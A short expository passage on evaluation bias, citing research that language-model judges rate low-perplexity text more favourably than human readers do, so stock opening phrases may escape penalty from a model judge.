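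Model judges may penalize stock wording less than readers do. Wataoka and colleagues (2025), cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that model judges tended to give higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds easy to predict. Stock phrases are easy to predict, so a model judge may not penalize an opening that a person has read many times, even if it lowers the score of an answer that is too long.
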